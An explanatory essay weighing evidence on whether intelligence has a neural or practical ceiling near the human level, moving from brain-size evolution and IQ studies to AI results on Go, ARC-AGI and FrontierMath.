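In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner calculated what brain size should evolve if animals divide their energy among brain, body and reproduction in the way that leaves the most descendants. In their model, a larger brain makes an animal better at getting food but uses energy that could go to growth or offspring. They varied the mix of challenges, and the model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60 per cent of the challenges came from the natural environment, 30 per cent from cooperating with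 others and 10 per cent from competition between groups. Competition between individuals did not help to explain human brain size.

González-Forero extended the approach in 2024 and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human line. In this version, selection favoured females with more mature egg follicles late in development, and brain size increased only because it was genetically linked to that trait. The link arose only when the environment was challenging and skills could keep accumulating, as they do with culture.

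In both models, brain growth stops at about the human size even though neither includes conduction delay or channel noise, so energy costs alone could have stopped it. The models don't prove that they did, because the mixture of challenges was chosen to fit the human brain, and other assumptions might fit equally well. The 2024 model also complicates the simple formula for fitness, because if the brain grew as a side effect of selection on something else, its size need not be the best trade-off between intelligence and energy.

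### Larger and smaller brains in the fossil record

Average brain volume in the genus *Homo* rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in people today, according to *From fossils to mind*. But *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, which lived much later than *Homo habilis*, had less than half our brain mass. This suggests that the benefits of a larger brain did not always outweigh the disadvantages.

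Neanderthals are evidence that human brains could grow larger. Cochrane and colleagues report that Neanderthal brain cavities were up to 20 per cent larger than ours, or about 1,620 cubic centimetres based on today's average. A brain that large is only about 6 per cent wider than ours, so signals would take about 6 per cent longer to cross it. Neanderthals lived by hunting and gathering for several hundred thousand years, which shows that a closely related people could bear and feed larger-brained children without modern food or medicine. Their larger brains do not show that they were more intelligent, and their heavier bodies may have needed some of the extra tissue.

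Researchers disagree about whether human brains have since become smaller. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues analysed 985 skulls and concluded that brains had shrunk within about the last 3,000 years. They suggested this happened because people in complex societies could rely more on knowledge stored by others. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. They objected that most of the skulls were very recent and few came from the period when the change supposedly happened. DeSilva's group replied that brains have shrunk since the last ice age, even if the date is uncertain.

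A real decline in brain size would suggest that natural selection had come to favor smaller brains, perhaps because smaller bodies or shared knowledge made some brain tissue less useful. It would be little evidence about the neural limit on brain size, since brains can shrink whether or not they are near that limit. Because of the sampling problem, the case for a sudden recent drop is weak.

### Heat, blood and hard knocks

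Cochrane and colleagues ruled out heat as the obstacle to a larger brain. They calculated that heat would not restrict a brain until it was at least ten times as wide as ours, or a thousand times the volume. They assumed that the brain gives off 50 watts, about three times the real figure, so they probably overstated the problem. Hofman cites their result as ten times the brain's present "size", which makes the limit sound much closer than it is.

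Pushing blood through a larger brain is also surprisingly easy. About 2.7 kilopascals of pressure is lost in the smallest vessels. By Cochrane and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of the brain's volume adds a new, wider set of vessels that loses only 63 per cent as much pressure as the set before. However many sets there are, the total cannot exceed

2.7 / (1 − 0.63) = 7.3 kilopascals

and a human heart produces about 13. Hofman agrees that a bigger brain could get enough blood, since the heart and vessels could evolve to deliver it. Elephants and whales already supply blood to brains several times as heavy as ours.

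Cochrane and colleagues also mention that a heavier brain would need a stronger neck and more protection from blows to the head. They call this the least important of the limits they considered, but later warn of "immense inertial shock problems" in a larger brain. They don't calculate how large these problems would be.

### What food and medicine have changed

As Bostrom and Sandberg pointed out, plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced the disadvantages of larger brains. An adult with twice as many neurons would need only about 330 more calories a day. A small child would need 43 per cent more food, which most families in rich countries could afford.

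Food has done less to ease the limit on a mother's energy. Dunsworth and colleagues report that well-fed women, like women who are short of food, save energy during pregnancy instead of using ever more. Formula can reduce the energy a mother needs after birth, but most of pregnancy has no substitute. A longer childhood would still take years of care, however much food was available.

Reducing the drawbacks of a large brain raises the brain size at which fitness peaks only if intelligence still helps people have more children. Even then, brains would not grow quickly. Guppy brain size changed within two generations because experimenters chose the parents by brain size, while people choose partners and decide how many children to have for many other reasons.

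## Brain size, intelligence and exceptional people

Experimenters can breed guppies for larger brains, but in people they can only study existing differences. Healthy adults' brains differ in volume by hundreds of cubic centimetres. People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests on average, which suggests that extra tissue is still useful at about human size. Exceptionally gifted people also provide evidence, because they show what a brain can do within an ordinary skull and on an ordinary diet.

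### Brain volume and test scores

Researchers can measure the brains of living people with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The first study to compare these measurements with IQ, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means either one predicts the other perfectly.

Larger studies have found a correlation about half as strong. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) combined results from over 8,000 people and estimated it at 0.24. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) found the same correlation in 26,764 people. It also tried 432 reasonable combinations of samples and statistical methods, which gave correlations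 from 0.10 to 0.37. Published correlations tended to be higher than unpublished ones, so 0.24 may be slightly too high.

Short or unreliable tests could instead make the estimate too low, because they add random error to people's scores, which weakens any measured link with brain size. In *Brain Volume and Intelligence* (2017), Gignac and Bates argued that the best estimate, based on healthy people who took thorough tests, is about 0.40. When Pietschnig and colleagues applied the same criteria to the newer data, they got 0.34.

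Two analyses used UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores among 13,608 people who had two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions. Correcting for the test's unreliability raised it to as much as 0.25. They controlled for height, sex, age and genetic ancestry, and the result was the same when they controlled for birthplace and neighbourhood poverty instead of ancestry. Grey matter contributed about twice as much as white matter. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, found a correlation of 0.28 between brain size and a measure of general intelligence that combined four tests, using data from 18,426 people.

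A correlation of 0.25 is therefore a fair summary. Brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in scores, which is the square of the correlation.

### Whether a larger brain raises intelligence

*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found that siblings with larger brains tend to have higher intelligence scores than their brothers and sisters. Within families, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people, and the correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19 in a second sample of 2,698. Siblings would not differ in this way if larger brains and higher scores went together only because well-off families have better food and schools. Earlier studies of siblings, which had fewer than 100 participants, found no such tendency.

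Siblings can still differ in health or schooling, and learning might enlarge parts of the brain. Schooling does not change a person's genes, so genetic studies can help rule out these explanations. A genome-wide association study compares many people's DNA at millions of places and looks for variants that are more common in people with more of some trait. If larger brains cause higher intelligence, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores. Other variants could raise scores without enlarging the brain, such as by improving synapses.

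The evidence fits this pattern, according to a review by Lee and Morris (2025). All 24 of the variants with the clearest effects on brain volume changed IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants with the clearest effects on IQ, only 151 changed brain volume in the same direction, compared with about 121 expected by chance. Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but note that the pattern weakens in larger studies that include more variants. They suggest that volume may be a stand-in for the true cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* also reports a modest overall correlation of 0.24 between the genetic influences on brain volume and on intelligence.

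Extra brain tissue therefore probably still adds some intelligence at human size. This means the curve I(n) introduced earlier is probably still rising at our number of neurons, as it should be at a fitness optimum, but the evidence doesn't show how much further it rises.

### What the correlation predicts for a doubled brain

The standard deviation of IQ scores, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, is 15 points. A correlation of 0.25 means that someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score 0.25 × 15, or about 4 points, above average. In Cox and colleagues' sample, average brain volume was 1,168 cubic centimetres, not counting fluid, and the standard deviation was 111. The predicted IQ for a brain of volume V is then

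IQ = 100 + 0.25 × 15 × (V − 1,168) / 111

| Brain | Volume (cubic centimetres) | Predicted IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee's | 400 | 74 |
| Average in the sample | 1,168 | 100 |
| One standard deviation above average | 1,279 | 104 |
| Three standard deviations above average | 1,501 | 111 |
| Twice the average | 2,336 | 139 |

By this formula, doubling the brain's size would add 39 points, giving a score that about one person in 230 reaches. The gain would be only 25 points using Nave and colleagues' estimate of 0.14 standard deviations per extra 100 cubic centimetres.

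The chimpanzee's score shows why neither forecast is reliable. Many people with an IQ of 74 can read, work and live independently, and nearly all of them can talk, while no chimpanzee has learned a human language. A formula based on differences between people doesn't account for the differences other than size between human and chimpanzee brains, or for any changes in wiring that a brain twice as large as ours would need.

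Nearly everyone in the sample had a brain between about 800 and 1,500 cubic centimetres, so there is no evidence that the line continues to 2,336. Nave and colleagues found that the link seems to weaken or disappear among the smallest and largest brains. The University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* points out that people with megalencephaly, a condition in which the brain grows abnormally large, typically score below average. But their brains have developed abnormally, so their scores are weak evidence of how a healthy brain of that size would perform.

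The formula could also be too pessimistic. Suppose intelligence depends on the number of neurons, and brain volume correlates only 0.5 with that number. The correlation between neuron number and IQ would then be 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5, and one standard deviation more neurons would add about 8 points instead of 4. Some people in each of the studies described earlier had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others, so a doubling might even fall within the present human range. However, researchers can count neurons only after death and seldom have IQ scores for the same people.

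Sex differences are further evidence that brain volume is a poor guide to intelligence. Men's brains are larger by 1.41 standard deviations on average, which would predict a gap of about 5 IQ points, yet there is little or no difference in average intelligence. Test makers have sometimes removed questions that favoured one sex, which weakens this evidence. Even so, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* says that other features of the brain probably compensate for size. Nave and colleagues give the example of the cortex, which is thicker in women. If such features do compensate, people can do the same thinking with noticeably less tissue, and an estimate of the neural limit based on volume alone would miss this.

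### Larger neurons, sparser branches and shorter paths

In 2018 Natalia Goriounova and her colleagues in Amsterdam examined healthy temporal lobe cortex that surgeons had removed to reach diseased tissue below it. The patients had taken IQ tests before surgery, and those with higher scores had neurons with longer, more complex dendrites. Their neurons also produced faster spikes during repeated firing, and simulations suggested that large dendrites help a neuron follow rapid changes in its input. The correlation between dendrite length and IQ was about 0.5, but that comparison included only 25 patients. The first MRI study of brain volume and IQ also found a correlation of about 0.5, but later studies found about half that.

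In 2022 the same laboratory reported that people with higher scores had a thicker left temporal cortex, with larger neurons that were further apart. This fits poorly with the idea that the best way to improve a brain is to pack in more and smaller neurons. It suggests that a neuron with larger dendrites may do enough extra processing to justify the space it takes up, at least in that part of the brain.

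In another 2018 study, Erhan Genç and his colleagues used scans that track the movement of water to estimate how densely dendrites and axons fill the cortex. Among 259 people, those with higher intelligence test scores had sparser and less branched dendrites. The team found the same pattern in another 498 people, so this result has better support than the one from surgery patients. Both results could be true despite their apparent conflict, because a few neurons with long dendrites could fill the tissue more loosely than many neurons with short ones. The scans also do not show individual dendrites.

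The link between IQ and short network paths, which Fox used in his case for biological limits, has held up less well. Van den Heuvel's study had only 19 participants. With so few people, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so a study that reports a link will usually overestimate it. Johann Kruschwitz and his colleagues repeated the test in 2018 with about 1,100 people and found no relationship between the overall efficiency of brain networks and intelligence. Both studies inferred connections between brain areas from activity that rises and falls together, which does not prove that axons connect those areas directly.

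Particular areas of the brain may still be linked to intelligence. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* reports that the surface area and network efficiency of some parts of the cortex help explain how genetic differences affect intelligence. But known features of the brain leave most of the differences in intelligence between people unexplained. Cox and colleagues combined several measures of grey and white matter and could account for only 5 per cent of the differences in general intelligence among middle-aged people and 14 per cent among older people.

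### The brains of famous people

Scientists have collected the brains of eminent people since the 1830s, but *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* notes that early attempts to find the source of their talent revealed little. The Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed 2,012 grams. The brain of Anatole France, a French novelist who won the Nobel Prize in 1921, weighed about half as much, at 1,017 grams, and Albert Einstein's weighed 1,230 grams.

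The formula above predicts a gap of about 32 IQ points between Turgenev and France, but nothing in their careers suggests such a difference. The weights are not strictly comparable, because France died at 80 and brains shrink with age. Anatomists also differed in how much fluid and membrane they removed before weighing. Still, France was one of the leading writers of his time with a brain about a third lighter than the male average of 1.5 kilograms.

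Researchers later reported that Einstein's brain had unusually wide parietal lobes and, in one of the four areas they sampled, unusually many supporting cells per neuron. These findings are weak evidence because every brain is unusual in some way. If 20 unrelated features of an ordinary brain are measured, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be among the most extreme 5 per cent. The researchers also knew whose brain it was, which made it easy to treat any oddity as an explanation of his genius.

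Von Neumann is a more interesting case for whether human intelligence could go higher. He made major contributions to quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers, and several outstanding scientists who worked with him thought he was much quicker than they were. Yet he had the same kind of neurons as everyone else and a head of ordinary size. There is no good evidence that brilliant people's brains need much more energy than other people's. In 1988 Richard Haier's group scanned eight volunteers as they solved reasoning puzzles and found that those with the best scores used less glucose in the cortex, although later studies had mixed results.

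Von Neumann's achievements suggest that a brain with the usual size, parts and energy supply can be much more capable than the average one. The average brain is therefore probably well below the neural limit. But his brain might have been close to the limit, since the best human performance so far only shows that the limit is at least that high.

It is also hard to say how much more capable von Neumann was. Only one person can be the first to solve a problem, so a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in fame. Von Neumann grew up in a wealthy family that hired private tutors for him, and equally able children without schooling left no record. People also repeat a great mathematician's feats of calculation and forget his mistakes.

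Training can produce exceptional performance without changing a person's general ability. Around 1980 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues trained a student with an ordinary memory to repeat lists of digits. After about 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 digits, up from 7. He was a runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could still remember only about six.

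IQ scores only rank people, so they cannot show how far the best minds are above the rest. If scores followed the usual bell curve exactly, the highest among 8 billion people would be about 195. Doubling the population would raise the expected top score by one or two points, even if the new people had the same range of abilities. Test makers could not check a score of 195, because their samples of a few thousand people are very unlikely to include anyone so rare.

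Records of people's later achievements avoid part of this problem. Camilla Benbow, David Lubinski and their colleagues have followed Americans who scored in the top 1 per cent on reasoning tests by the age of 13. Decades later, those in the top quarter of that group had earned more patents and published more scientific work than those in the bottom quarter. Family and opportunity may explain some of the gap. But the result counts against Chollet's suggestion that exceptional intelligence adds little to what people can achieve, and it gives no sign that the benefits of intelligence run out near the top of the human range.

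### Savants

A savant has a remarkable skill alongside a general disability. Kim Peek, who helped inspire the film *Rain Man*, remembered the contents of thousands of books but had trouble buttoning his clothes. He was born without a corpus callosum. Like Shereshevskii's case, his seems to support Hills and Hertwig's view that brains gain one ability at the expense of another.

Some people acquire such skills after brain damage. The neurologist Bruce Miller described patients with dementia who began to paint well as they lost language and social judgement. Allan Snyder tried to produce a similar effect temporarily by using magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the left temporal lobe. In one small study, most volunteers became better at guessing the number of dots on a screen. If these effects are real, ordinary brains contain abilities that other brain activity usually suppresses.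 That would support Kaura's suggestion that a machine could gain from temporarily turning off some of its abilities.

Damage rarely produces such gains, however, and most people born without a corpus callosum are not savants. Savants also tend to practise their skill an extraordinary amount. In 2017 Martin Dresler and his colleagues taught beginners a technique that memory champions use, which involves imagining each item at a place along a familiar route. After about six weeks of half-hour sessions, the beginners could recall 62 words from a list of 72, up from 26. They did not have to become worse at anything else, so an outstanding memory for lists does not require a serious trade-off in the brain.

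Savants show that neurons can store and retrieve far more detail than most people need. Savants are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because their best-known skills are in music, drawing, arithmetic, calendars and memory, where a person can become very skilled by concentrating on one kind of material.

### Whether better combinations of genes are possible

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that human genes leave room for intelligence far beyond that of anyone who has lived. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for at least half of the variation in adult IQ, and association studies suggest that thousands of genetic variants contribute, each with a tiny effect. Everyone has a mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants, and a person with only the helpful ones would be beyond the present IQ scale if the effects simply added up.

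Suppose that there are N places in the DNA where a variant matters, that the helpful version makes up half of all copies in the population, and that all the effects are equal. Everyone has two copies of each place, so the average person has N helpful copies out of a possible 2N. The standard deviation of that number is √(N/2), which puts the perfect score

N / √(N/2) = √(2N)

genetic standard deviations above the average. With 10,000 places, this comes to 141. If genes account for half of the differences in IQ, it corresponds to 100 ordinary standard deviations, or 1,500 IQ points. Each helpful copy adds only 0.15 points. The chance of one person inheriting all 20,000 helpful copies is about 1 in 10⁶⁰²⁰, so nobody has ever come close. Hsu accepted that IQ scores might have no meaning in that range, but expected such a person to be far more capable than anyone in history.

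Carl Shulman and Bostrom made more cautious estimates in the same year, in a paper on choosing between embryos. They assumed that the genetic potential of a couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. On the most favourable assumptions, the best of ten embryos would then be 11.5 points above the average, and the best of a hundred 18.8 points above it. Repeating the choice over several generations could add much more, because the chosen embryos' genes would combine in new ways. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten would add less than 130 points, because of diminishing returns. They put the limit from adding up all helpful variants at between 100 and 300 points.

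Bostrom and Sandberg's test applies here too. If these variants are so helpful, why has natural selection not already given them to everyone? A plausible answer is that selection hardly acts on a variant that adds 0.15 IQ points, especially when new mutations keep appearing. Some variants may also have drawbacks, and several seem to raise the likelihood of autism slightly. Combining many small genetic effects can produce large changes, but it can also cause harm. By 2005, breeders had produced meat chickens that weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from 1957, but fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems.

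A more basic difficulty is that effects that add up within the present range may stop doing so beyond it. Suppose that x is the number of standard deviations above average that simple addition predicts, and that the true result is

20 × tanh(x / 20)

where tanh is a function that rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. For someone 3 standard deviations above average, this gives 2.98 instead of 3, too small a difference for any study to detect. For Hsu's perfect score of 100, it gives 20. Even if the curve levelled off at 8 standard deviations, the person at 3 would only drop to 2.87. The people alive today cannot show where the levelling off begins, so the genetic argument cannot replace the physical evidence about neurons. If neurons can support only slightly more intelligence than the best human brains have, the effects of the variants must shrink as people approach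 that level.

Critics also point out that genetic scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. A variant can seem to raise intelligence because it is more common in families that give their children a better education. Lee and Morris describe a check on this, which uses the parents' genetic scores to isolate the part of a child's score that comes from the random mixing of genes at conception. That part's effect on IQ is about 80 per cent of the uncorrected estimate. Because the share of IQ differences a score explains depends on the square of its effect, about 64 per cent of the score's apparent predictive power is real.

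Family effects are therefore a weak objection to the idea that better combinations of genetic variants exist, but choosing those combinations is very difficult. Most genetic scores have explained no more than about a tenth of the differences in IQ, and many of the variants they use are only located near the ones that affect IQ. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and his colleagues calculated that choosing the embryo with the highest score would typically gain about 2.5 IQ points. Repeated selection would also require making eggs and sperm from the cells of embryos, which nobody can yet do reliably in humans.

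Hsu's figure of 1,500 points depends on genetic effects continuing to add up over more than ten times the range anyone has observed. But even if they kept adding up for only two or three standard deviations beyond the most intelligent people alive, some combinations of ordinary human genes that no one has had would produce a more intelligent brain than any in history, without a new kind of neuron.

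## Whether machine performance levels off near the human level

Kelly suggested that intelligence itself might have a maximum near the human level, and Chollet thinks people are already close to the best possible efficiency in learning. The most gifted people show only how high human intelligence has gone so far, but machines can test whether there is such a maximum. If there is, machines should improve quickly while they are behind people and then level off near the best human performance, whatever they are made of. If there is not, they should pass the human level without slowing down.

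If machine performance levelled off near the human level, the result would be hard to interpret. A program that only imitates human experts might stop at their level because it has nothing better to imitate, and a test might have no questions hard enough to distinguish an expert from something better. A machine that goes well beyond the best human performance on a task is easier to interpret, because it shows that the limit for that task is above the human level.

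### How far Go programs went past people

Go is a good test because players' ratings have no top score. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should win this share of their games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. DeepMind rated that version at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, a year and a half later, at 5,185. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, so with a gap this large the older program should win about one game in 4,000. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the older program after 36 hours of training. Progress eventually slowed, but far above the older program's level. AlphaGo Zero also played on four of Google's AI chips, while the older program had used 48 of an earlier type.

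These ratings rest mostly on games between programs, so they show only roughly how far the programs are from human players. But the programs are clearly ahead. In early 2017 an intermediate version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its fast online games against top professionals, and AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against that version.

Human players then got better too. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and his colleagues compared over 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a strong program. The quality of the moves had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo appeared. Sukwoong Choi's group found the largest gains early in the game, where players can partly rely on memorised sequences. Even so, the long plateau among full-time professionals was evidently not a limit on what neurons can do. But professionals still have almost no chance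 against the best programs in an even game, so their improvement does not show that a human brain could reach their level.

Go programs also have weaknesses, so a machine can be far better than people on average and still lose in a way that a person would easily avoid. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program to look for mistakes in the play of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program's games showed that KataGo often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games.

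### Skill and the speed of learning

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. A professional who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a system that learns poorly can still reach any level of skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as learning efficiency, taking into account both prior knowledge and practice. By that definition, machines' performance at Go is not evidence that they are more intelligent than people.

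Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules and takes a person about five minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure they were solvable, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

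Machines soon caught up on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best team in the foundation's 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of them. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4 per cent for the model of that name, made by the AI company Anthropic. The 2026 competition ended in December with a winning score of 91.25 per cent, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The winning system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Four teams passed 85 per cent, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before.

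The foundation doubts that all of this progress came from better learning. A developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check its answers automatically and train it on the correct solutions. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used ARC's numbers for colours in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although its instructions didn't mention them. Its training probably included a lot of ARC data.

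### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody tells them what these actions do or how to win. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and made them different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

A machine's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes. If the median person who completed the level took h actions and the machine took a, the level score is

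(h / a)²

with a small allowance for beating the human figure. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. A machine that matched people on the first level of one such game in ten, and completed nothing else, would score about 0.5 per cent. That was the best score at launch.

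ARC Prize describes its ARC-AGI-3 games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, which means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. Its report *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, where people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90 per cent is therefore too high. A machine that completes nearly every game does better than a typical person.

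| Model | Standard harness (%) | OpenAI's context management (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The test conditions changed slightly over this period. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent at launch, when scores were still measured against the second-best player instead of the median one. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced reworded instructions for models, and the foundation did not retest the six earlier models with them. Neither change could plausibly explain a rise of more than 60 points.

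The two columns differ in what the model can remember. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. Under the standard harness, the model can keep notes, but the rest of its reasoning disappears after each move. OpenAI's harness preserves that reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score under the standard harness. Most of the difference therefore came from better memory rather than longer thinking.

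The fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent, both under the standard harness. Many people instead compared the 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The figure of 38.3 comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and may cover a different set of games.

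The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model is tested with the same setup. OpenAI's version seems fairer for comparing machines with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings of this kind if they are available to all users and weren't developed for the test. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game and zero on another with one such harness, built by researchers at Duke University.

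### Whether Astra learned faster than people

With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It worked out the rules of each game and recorded them in its own compact notation, writing "extend8 to3", for example, for moving one part of a mechanism. The foundation had expected even successful machines to need much more trial and error than people.

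This result is the best evidence so far against Chollet's view that people learn almost as efficiently as possible. If he were right, a machine could not learn new games in half as many moves. But the comparison is with the median player, and the best people also beat the median. The machine may also have needed fewer moves partly because it planned a shorter route once the rules were clear, which is a different skill from discovering them.

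Past training is a harder problem, because Chollet's definition takes earlier experience into account. Opus 5 and Astra both came out after the format of the games was public, so their developers could have trained them on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. One would expect these results if part of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice on similar games, but they don't prove that Anthropic trained it on them.

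Astra's result shows that a trained machine can master a new game in fewer moves than a typical adult, who also brings years of experience to the task. It does not show that Astra would learn faster than a person if both started from the same point.

### Tests that run out

A machine gets the maximum score of 100 per cent on a game in ARC-AGI-3 if it matches the median player on every level. Astra was using about half as many actions as people, and a machine that used a tenth as many would get the same score. A graph of the best scores would therefore rise steeply and go flat at the human level, even if machines kept improving.

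Models have similarly come close to the maximum score on a mathematics test. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when the test appeared in July 2025. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives Astra's score in September 2026 as 97.6 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 and describes it as the most the test can measure. Between the two scores, Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model in July 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

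No single mathematician could be expected to solve problems from so many fields. But people wrote the questions and worked out the answers, so even a perfect score cannot show that a machine knows more than mathematicians do collectively. Solving a previously unsolved problem can show this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved several, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about covering networks with loops that mathematicians had been trying to settle since the 1970s. If the proof is correct, the model did something no person had done, although someone might have found a proof later.

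How much further machines can go also depends on the task. Any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better, however intelligent. In Go, nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play. A machine that scores near the human level may have reached the limit of the task or the test, or it may still be improving.

### Where people are still ahead

Language models need far more text than children do. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text.

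The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because it also learned programming, law and dozens of languages from this text, and because a child can see and handle the things people talk about. In a 2023 competition called BabyLM, models trained on no more than 100 million words did well on tests of grammar. Still, people learn much more from each sentence. This supports Chollet's view that human learning is unusually efficient, but it also suggests that machines could improve a lot. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child and still read trillions of words would presumably know and understand far more than today's machines.

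People are also cheaper, at least on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. Human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At the 42 per cent success rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per completed game, about a tenth of Astra's cost per game. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a player's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Like electricity use, cost limits how many such machines people can run, but it doesn't limit how well each one can perform.

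Machines are weakest, compared with experts, on work that cannot be checked automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that present models do best where they already have plenty of knowledge and a computer can check their answers exactly. A computer can check results in games and many mathematical problems, but not whether a research question is worth choosing. Newer models also do not improve evenly. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the blogger thezvi judged OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra to be intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness.

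In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave systems based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The systems did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The study covered only two cases, and both models are older than Astra. The results show machines falling short of good researchers, but they don't show performance levelling off near the human level. Evidence of that would require several generations of models that came close to the best researchers and then stopped improving, on a test where higher scores were still possible.
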